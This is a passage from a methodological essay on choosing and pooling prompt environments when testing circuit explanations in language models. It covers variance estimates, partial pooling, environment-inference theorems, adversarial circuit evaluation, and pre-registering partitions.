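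The exact numbers are uncertain because four models are too few to show reliably how much models vary. Noël repeated the study on six Qwen3 models and four OLMo-2 models. Some correlations were again positive and others negative, and the variance from the interaction between models and wrappers again exceeded the variance between models. But the models' share of the variance was 3.2% in Qwen3 and 13.1% in OLMo-2. For OLMo-2, about ten wrappers would be enough for a reliability of 0.80.

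All of these figures concern comparisons between models. They don't mean that a test within one model needs nine templates. For that, the researcher has to put the objects being compared into the formula and estimate the variances again. Suppose the aim is to rank the attention heads of one model by their effect on agreement. Let the variance between heads be 1, the interaction between head and template 2, and the remaining variance 8, with separate prompts for each template. The reliability with k templates and n prompts from each is

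1 / (1 + 2/k + 8/(k × n))

Four templates cannot exceed 0.67, even with unlimited prompts. Twelve templates with eight prompts each, 96 in total, reach 0.80.

### When pooling hides a change

The same prompts can form two environments or forty. Coarse environments can conceal exactly the change that the test should find. Suppose patching a head changes the logit difference by +0.8 on one template and −0.2 on another. A researcher compares sentences about sport with sentences about cooking, and each topic contains the two templates in equal parts. The average effect is 0.3 in both topics:

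(0.8 − 0.2)/2 = 0.3

The explanation passes, although the head promotes the right answer on one template and suppresses it on the other. Treating each template as a separate environment would reveal this. Averaging over the two name orders in IOI similarly hid a difference between circuits.

Pooling can also create a false change. If 80% of the sport sentences use the first template, the average for sport is 0.6, against 0.3 for cooking. The test then fails even though topic has no effect. Keeping the same mixture of templates in every environment prevents this but hides the difference between templates again, so the researcher needs the results for each template in either case.

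Peters and colleagues describe pooling environments as a trade-off between identifying causes and statistical power. Merging gives each test more data but can remove the variation that distinguishes a cause from other candidates. Merging too much is a safe error in their full procedure, because the method then returns fewer causes, but it is unsafe when testing one nominated explanation, because that explanation becomes more likely to pass when it should fail.

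### The cost of cutting finely

Finer cuts leave fewer prompts in each environment. Suppose a researcher has 400 prompts, and effects on single prompts have a standard deviation of 1. The last column below gives the smallest difference that is significant when the researcher compares each environment with all the others together. The calculation divides the 5% significance level by the number of environments, as Peters and colleagues do. Two environments need only one comparison, so it uses the full 5%.

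| Environments | Prompts in each | Standard error of each average | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| 8 | 50 | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| 40 | 10 | 0.32 | 1.03 |

With 40 environments, the test would miss most differences smaller than 1. But without the correction for multiple comparisons, testing all 780 pairs of environments at the 5% level would produce about 39 false alarms if all the effects were equal. Using many environments takes even more work for circuits, since each environment needs several repeated extractions.

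Fine cuts can also multiply near-duplicates. "Then, Lisa and Sara went to the garden" and "After Lisa and Sara went to the garden" are two templates, but the second adds little if the model treats them alike. Suppose 20 templates form four families of five, and effects within a family have a correlation of 0.8. The number of independent templates that would be equally informative about the average is

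20 / (1 + 4 × 0.8) = 4.8

Using n = 20 in the sampling bound would then be badly misleading. One template from each of 20 families would give far more information for the same number of prompts.

Peters and colleagues suggest either deciding in advance how much to pool or trying several versions and adjusting the significance level for the extra tests. For a model's internals, a reasonable starting point is to split environments by any factor that a named rival explanation depends on, such as name order, and to pool over fillers such as places and objects. Researchers can check the pooled factors afterwards with the same data if they report the check as exploratory.

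### Nested and crossed factors

When environments involve two factors, such as language and template, how they are combined affects how many environments there really are. In a nested design, each language has its own templates, so a difference between English and Spanish might come from the templates. In a crossed design, every template appears in every language, so differences between templates largely cancel out when languages are compared.

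Suppose there are five templates per language, the standard deviation between templates is 0.5, and the languages' effects on a given template vary with a standard deviation of 0.2 beyond that. Ignoring noise from single prompts, the standard error of the difference between two languages is about 0.34 if the design is nested:

√(2 × (0.25 + 0.04)/5) = 0.34

Crossing the templates removes the 0.25 and reduces the error to 0.13. But the templates have to translate well, and the conclusion covers only templates that exist in both languages.

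Crossing factors creates many cells from few independent choices. Franco and colleagues combined four languages, four frames and two name orders, which makes 32 cells but still only four languages, so putting n = 32 into the sampling bound would be wrong. Noël found that treating the 36 wrappers in a six-by-six crossing as independent draws gave the full design a reliability of 0.629, whereas accounting for the crossing gave 0.257.

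### Partial pooling

A researcher doesn't have to choose between one average for all templates and a separate, noisy estimate for each. A hierarchical model treats the templates' effects as draws from a common distribution, with a mean μ and a spread τ, and estimates everything together. If a template's own estimate has standard error s, the result gives that estimate a weight of

τ² / (τ² + s²)

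and gives the rest of the weight to μ. Suppose μ is 0.4, τ is 0.2 and one template's estimate is 0.8. If s is 0.3, the weight is 0.31 and the combined estimate is 0.52. If more prompts reduce s to 0.1, the weight rises to 0.8 and the combined estimate to 0.72. Small environments therefore borrow from the others, and large ones mostly speak for themselves.

The spread τ also measures invariance directly. A small τ with a narrow interval around it means the effect is nearly the same on every template. This single estimate replaces hundreds of pairwise comparisons.

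Madaleno and colleagues turn this model into a test with two parts. One asks whether a variable has an effect that is clearly different from zero. The other is a pooling factor, which compares how much the estimated effects differ between environments with how much the true effects might differ, given the uncertainty:

pooling factor = 1 − (variance of the estimated effects) / (expected variance of the true effects)

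They prove that, under their assumptions and with enough data, the pooling factor approaches 1 if the effect is the same everywhere and 0 if it isn't. With little data, however, the model pulls every estimate towards the mean, so the estimated effects hardly vary and the pooling factor is close to 1 whether or not the true effects differ. A high value from ten prompts per template is not evidence of invariance, so the researcher should also report the interval for τ.

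The test for a non-zero effect has a similar weakness. It counts any value within a range around zero, called the region of practical equivalence, as no effect. Madaleno and colleagues set the region's half-width at a tenth of the estimate's own standard deviation. A 95% interval is about 20 times as wide as that region and can never fit inside it, so the test can't be used to show that an effect is negligible. For a patching experiment, it would be better to set the region in advance in units of the outcome, for instance ±0.1 in the logit difference.

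Partial pooling also needs a suitable distribution. If templates fall into two groups, as the agreement frames in GPT-2 small did, fitting a single bell curve will pull both groups' estimates towards a middle value that describes neither. Plotting the separate estimates before pooling them is a simple way to check for this.

### Planning from a pilot

A small pilot can supply the variances that these calculations need. Suppose the aim is to estimate a head's average effect over a population of templates, with a standard error of 0.1:

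1. **Run the pilot.** Draw eight templates at random and test 20 prompts from each. Say the variance between prompts within a template is 1, and the variance of the eight template averages is 0.30.
2. **Separate the sources.** Sampling noise contributes 1/20 = 0.05 to the variance of the averages, which leaves 0.25 for real differences between templates.
3. **Choose the prompts per template.** The most economical number is √(cost ratio × σ_P²/σ_T²), where the cost ratio is the cost of one more template divided by the cost of one more prompt. If writing and checking a template costs as much as running 100 prompts, this gives √(100 × 1/0.25) = 20.
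4. **Choose the number of templates.** The variance has to fall to 0.1² = 0.01, so the study needs (0.25 + 1/20)/0.01 = 30 templates, or 600 prompts in all.
5. **Allow for error in the pilot.** Eight templates give a rough estimate of the variance between them. The 95% interval around 0.30 runs from about 0.13 to 1.24 if template averages are normally distributed, which corresponds to anything from 13 to 124 templates. Planning for a variance of 0.55, which the true value has roughly an 80% chance of not exceeding, gives 55.

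If the claim is instead that the explanation fails on at most 5% of templates, the sampling bound requires at least 59 templates, and more if the researcher expects any failures. If the claim is only that the head doesn't follow the most recent noun, the number of templates matters less than whether the nouns disagree. In that case, the researcher should use the pilot to measure how many prompts it takes to detect the predicted change, and put the budget toward those prompts.

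The pilot can also show that the planned environments are cut too finely. If the averages of the eight templates vary no more than sampling noise would produce, a larger study could use fewer templates and vary another factor instead, such as name order or language. But the averages may agree only because the eight templates are similar, so a few deliberately different ones are worth adding before concluding that templates don't matter.

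## Should the researcher or the model draw the partition?

A researcher who wants to rule out a particular rival explanation should draw the partition, because they can choose environments that distinguish it from the proposed explanation. When the rivals are unknown, an algorithm can group prompts by how the model processes them, or a search can look for inputs on which the explanation fails. Both methods may reveal differences that no one had thought to test, but the partitions they suggest are hypotheses that need testing on new prompts.

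Other sciences face the same choice. *Against All Likelihood* cites the philosopher Federica Russo, who found no "golden recipe" for selecting environments in social science. It also cites Robert Nozick, who argued that scientists use what they learn about which facts are objective to correct their view of which changes those facts should survive, and vice versa. For example, name order in IOI hardly matters to a human reader, but Franco and colleagues found that it divides GPT-2 small's circuits into two groups, so later tests of that model should vary it.

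### Naming a rival

This approach works best when the rival explanation is a rule about the text, such as agreeing with the most recent noun, because the researcher can then tell from the prompts alone where the two explanations make different predictions.

A partition drawn by the researcher covers only the rival explanations someone has thought of. Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Environments with XRM*, argue that the patterns that mislead a model "might be alien or invisible to humans". They trained classifiers on handwritten digits with misleading colours. On the group of images where accuracy was lowest, one training method scored 10.1% using the groups people had originally defined and 69.7% using groups found by an algorithm.

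### Grouping prompts by how the model processes them

Rai and colleagues add a grouping step to ordinary circuit discovery:

1. Score every connection's contribution to the model's behaviour on each prompt.
2. For each prompt, keep the smallest set of connections that accounts for 99% of the total score.
3. Compress these patterns to 20 numbers per prompt and sort the prompts into clusters with a standard algorithm.
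4. Find a circuit for each cluster and test it on held-out prompts of every kind.
5. Repeat step 4 with random groups of prompts, as a control.

The method is most useful when a dataset mixes mechanisms without anyone knowing. Given an unlabeled mixture of IOI and copying prompts for GPT-2 small, it formed seven clusters, each containing only one task. The circuits from the copying clusters had near-zero faithfulness on almost all the IOI prompts, and vice versa. Circuits from random groups worked on both tasks, so they did not reveal that the data contained two mechanisms.

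Within a single task, the results were weaker. Rai and colleagues had found seven pairs of task variants in which neither variant's circuit worked on the other. The clusters mostly kept these variants apart. In four pairs the cluster circuits clearly divided the variants between them, while random groups showed a boundary in two. For variants whose circuits transferred in at least one direction, clusters were not consistently more structured than random groups. The automatic criterion also split these smaller datasets too finely, so the researchers had to set the number of clusters to the number of variants, which let their own partition influence the result.

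### Stability that the grouping guarantees

Wu and colleagues propose defining a task as the prompts that engage the same circuit. An invariance test would be circular if it used those groups as its environments. The prompts are grouped because they share a circuit, so finding a stable circuit within each group is not evidence of anything.

An algorithm that groups prompts by their measured effects can produce convincing groups from pure noise. Suppose patching a head changes the logit difference by 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 1 between prompts, and the variation is normally distributed and comes only from chance combinations of names and objects. Splitting the prompts at the median effect produces two groups, with averages of 1.30 and −0.30. The head seems to help in one group and do harm in the other, and the standard deviation within each group falls to 0.60. Running the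 same prompts again gives the same result, because the model's calculations don't change.

New prompts can expose the mistake if the researcher can assign them to groups without measuring the effect again. Suppose the first group happened to contain more sentences about shops. If the researcher sorts new prompts by whether they mention a shop, both groups will average about 0.5. With a real grouping, such as name order, the difference between the groups will reappear. Rai and colleagues leave open how to assign new prompts to clusters and what to do with clusters that no one can describe.

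Some tests between groups are also informative. When the algorithm separated the prompts by their connections, the groups' circuits are almost certain to have low overlap, so finding it adds little information. Failure to transfer is more informative, because circuits that share few connections often work on each other's prompts. The researcher should therefore test transfer between groups and compare it with transfer between random groups of the same size.

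### Why pooled data can't reveal the environments

This difficulty arose in classifier training before it appeared in circuit discovery. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (2020) proposed a method for training classifiers when nobody has recorded the environments. The method searches for the division of the data that most strongly violates invariance, then trains a classifier to be invariant across the resulting groups.

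*ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) proved that no method can do this in general from inputs and labels alone. Its example uses images with two features, shape and colour, and a yes-or-no label. In one world, shape determines the label, apart from some random errors, and colour is a surface cue. In the other, the roles are reversed. The table shows how often each feature matches the label.

| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Pooled |
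|---|---|---|---|
| World 1: shape | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| World 1: colour | 80% | 90% | 85% |
| World 2: shape | 80% | 70% | 75% |
| World 2: colour | 85% | 85% | 85% |

If the environments are recorded, the invariant feature is easy to identify in either world. After pooling, the two worlds produce exactly the same data, so any method must give the same answer for both and be wrong in one. Lin and colleagues prove that every pooled dataset of this general type could also have come from another world with a different invariant feature.

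They also built image datasets for the two worlds. The 2020 method relied on shape both times, so its accuracy on new data was 67.2% in the first world and 17.8% in the second. A method that received the true environments scored 66.4% and 84.7%.

Extra information about each example, such as when or where someone took a photograph, can solve the problem if it meets two conditions. First, it must not help predict the label once the invariant features are known. Second, for every surface cue, there must be some way of dividing the data by this information that changes the cue's relation to the label. Dividing the data by the label itself violates the first condition, which is another reason not to sort prompts by the model's answer.

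Researchers who write their own prompts usually have suitable information, since they know each prompt's template, language and source. The theorem matters more to someone who collects prompts from the web and hopes that clustering will reveal the environments. Activations don't supply the missing information about where a prompt came from, because the model computes them from the prompt. Clustering activations works only if prompts with similar activations share a mechanism, which is an added assumption.

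Later methods also add assumptions. *Provably Invariant Learning Without Domain Information* (Tan et al., 2023) proves that attributes independent of the label can provide a partition if the data meet certain conditions. Pezeshki and colleagues assume that networks learn surface cues early, which cause confident mistakes. They train two classifiers on different halves of the data and push each to imitate the confident mistakes the other makes on the half it wasn't trained on. The examples that either classifier gets wrong form one environment, and the rest form the other.

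Across seven datasets, one training method averaged 78.1% worst-group accuracy with these environments, compared with 70.1% with human-defined groups. This is a good result for training, but if the easily learned feature were the real cause, the method would presumably treat it as the cue. Its partition also depends on the label, so it doesn't meet the requirements of invariant causal prediction. For graph data, *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (2023) reaches the same negative conclusion as Lin and colleagues, and adds that researchers can't verify the conditions that would make inference possible without further assumptions.

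### Asking the model for environments

A language model can also suggest environments in words. *Against All Likelihood* sketches a procedure in which the model lists perspectives that could change its answer to a question, answers from each one, and extracts what the answers have in common. The proposal concerns the truth of answers, not circuits, but its two main cautions apply to both.

If a test uses too many environments, whatever holds across all of them may explain very little. For example, the few connections common to all of Makou and colleagues' word-frequency conditions did the task badly on their own in Pythia-1.4B. Requiring an explanation to survive every conceivable change would eliminate useful explanations along with bad ones.

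Different contexts given to one model are also not independent sources. They can reveal the effects of framing, but not errors that run through the model's whole training corpus. Similarly, if a researcher asks the model under study to write paraphrases for a test, the model may favour wordings that it processes in the same way. *Against All Likelihood* recommends getting environments from other models, retrieved documents or experiments.

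### Searching for inputs on which the explanation fails

A search is most useful when an explanation does well on average and someone needs to know how badly it can fail. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) tested published circuits for IOI, greater-than and the docstring task, in which a small model predicts the next parameter name in a Python function's documentation. For each task they drew 1,000 prompts and 1,000 replacement prompts, whose activations replaced those outside the circuit. They ran all million combinations and measured the KL divergence between the circuit's output and the full model's.

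| Task | Average | 99th percentile | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

The worst IOI cases often involved a romantic object, such as a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that these words activate parts of the model that are otherwise dormant. The greater-than circuit was more robust, and its top answer matched the model's even in the ten worst cases.

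They also calculated that such a study needs about 1,050 independent samples for the sample's 99.5th percentile to have a 95% chance of being at least as high as the true 99th percentile. No such calculation can bound the worst case, because a rarer and worse input may always exist.

*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether circuits choose the same wrong name as GPT-2 small on the 884 of 100,000 IOI prompts that the model got wrong. With everything outside the circuit fixed at its average, the original 26-head circuit and three kinds of automatically discovered circuit matched 97.3% to 99.5% of the model's correct answers but only 11.4% to 41.7% of its errors.

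This partition depends on the model's output, which is legitimate here because the claim under test is that the circuit gives the same answer as the model, whether the model is right or wrong. The groups do differ in difficulty, however, because the model's errors may be near-ties that a small disturbance can reverse. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared errors with correct answers that the model had preferred by a similar margin. For one Llama circuit on science questions, this matching lowered agreement on correct answers from 80.0% to 46.7%, below the 54.9% for errors. On IOI, the circuits still agreed with the model less often on errors.

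Zhang and colleagues traced most of the missing errors to specific attention heads at specific positions in the prompt. They restored the outputs of 63 such combinations of head and position, then tested the enlarged circuit on 26,000 new prompts. It reproduced 75.1% of the model's errors, up from 14.2%, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Random additions of the same kind reproduced at most 41.3% of the errors.

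The object in the sentence again mattered. When the researchers replaced what the added heads read from a word such as "bone" with what they would have read from "snack", the circuit returned to the right name on 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors. This supports the earlier hint that the original circuit omits the object's influence. It doesn't confirm the idea about romantic objects, because Zhang and colleagues compared only the two names, while the 2024 study compared probabilities for every possible next word.

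Another option is to replace the search with a proof. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) defines a circuit as robust if its output stays within a set tolerance of the model's for every input in a continuous region, such as all small disturbances of some chosen inputs. The researcher has to specify the region and the tolerance first. For language models, though, a paraphrase may lie far outside any small region around the original prompt. *Certified Circuits* (2026) instead offers guarantees about the effect of adding, removing or replacing examples in the dataset used to find the circuit. These guarantees protect against an unlucky choice of examples, but not against a new kind of prompt.

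### When a failure counts against the explanation

Whether a failure counts against a claim depends on the claim's scope. A researcher might claim that the IOI circuit reproduces GPT-2 small's choice of name on at least 95% of prompts from 15 templates, with names, places and objects from fixed lists. If "necklace" is on the list, romantic prompts are within that scope. DoubleIO prompts, which repeat both names, are outside it, so failure on them limits how far the explanation extends but doesn't refute the claim.

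This claim also covers the model's errors, but the circuit can miss most of them and still pass. Errors make up less than 1% of prompts, so the original circuit's overall agreement is nearly 99%. A researcher who wants to explain the errors needs to set a separate threshold for them. If the claim is only about how the model finds the right name, it doesn't cover the errors.

A single bad case refutes a claim that a relation is invariant "on every prompt", but it is little evidence against a claim that the relation holds "on average" or "on 95% of prompts". The philosopher James Woodward, whom *Against All Likelihood* quotes, counts a relation as invariant if it holds to an appropriate level of approximation, so the researcher should state a tolerance.

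Some failures come from the test procedure. Seven of the ten worst docstring cases used the same replacement prompt, which contained a parameter called "file" that the circuit then tended to predict. The original dataset restricted more tightly which replacements could be paired with each prompt. The choice of replacement wouldn't matter if the parts outside the circuit played no role, so the failure counts against a claim that the circuit is complete, but it doesn't show that the circuit misdescribes what its own heads do.

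A researcher may respond to a failure by narrowing the claim, for instance to IOI prompts without romantic objects. This is reasonable, and close to the mutual correction that Nozick described, but the narrower claim needs new evidence. Otherwise, a researcher could defend any explanation against any test by excluding the prompts on which it failed.

### Choosing the partition before seeing the results

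Trying several partitions makes it easy to get whichever result one wants. Suppose the tests are independent. If a wrong explanation has an 80% chance of failing on each of ten partitions, the chance that it passes on at least one is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. Testing a correct explanation on 20 partitions at the 5% level gives a 64% chance of at least one false failure.

The first safeguard is to write down the scope of the test before running it, including the kinds of prompt, the property that should stay the same, the tolerance, and whether the model's errors count. Zhang and colleagues recommend dividing the prompts once into those the model answers correctly and those it answers incorrectly, then using the same two groups for every circuit, circuit size and way of switching components off. They also recommend choosing the circuit sizes before the final evaluation and reporting results for each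 group separately.

It also helps to hold back whole environments, such as six of the 15 agreement templates, until the researcher has clustered the other nine and predicted where the six belong. Held-out prompts from the nine would be a weaker test because they share the peculiarities of those templates.

The researcher should report every partition tried, including those that showed nothing and those abandoned halfway. This matters more as AI agents take over the work, since an agent can try hundreds of partitions overnight. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) found that agents built on stronger models usually proposed well-grounded explanations of circuits but often failed to validate them, because their test plans were incomplete or they made errors running code. It recommends keeping failed and incomplete experiments visible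 to human reviewers.
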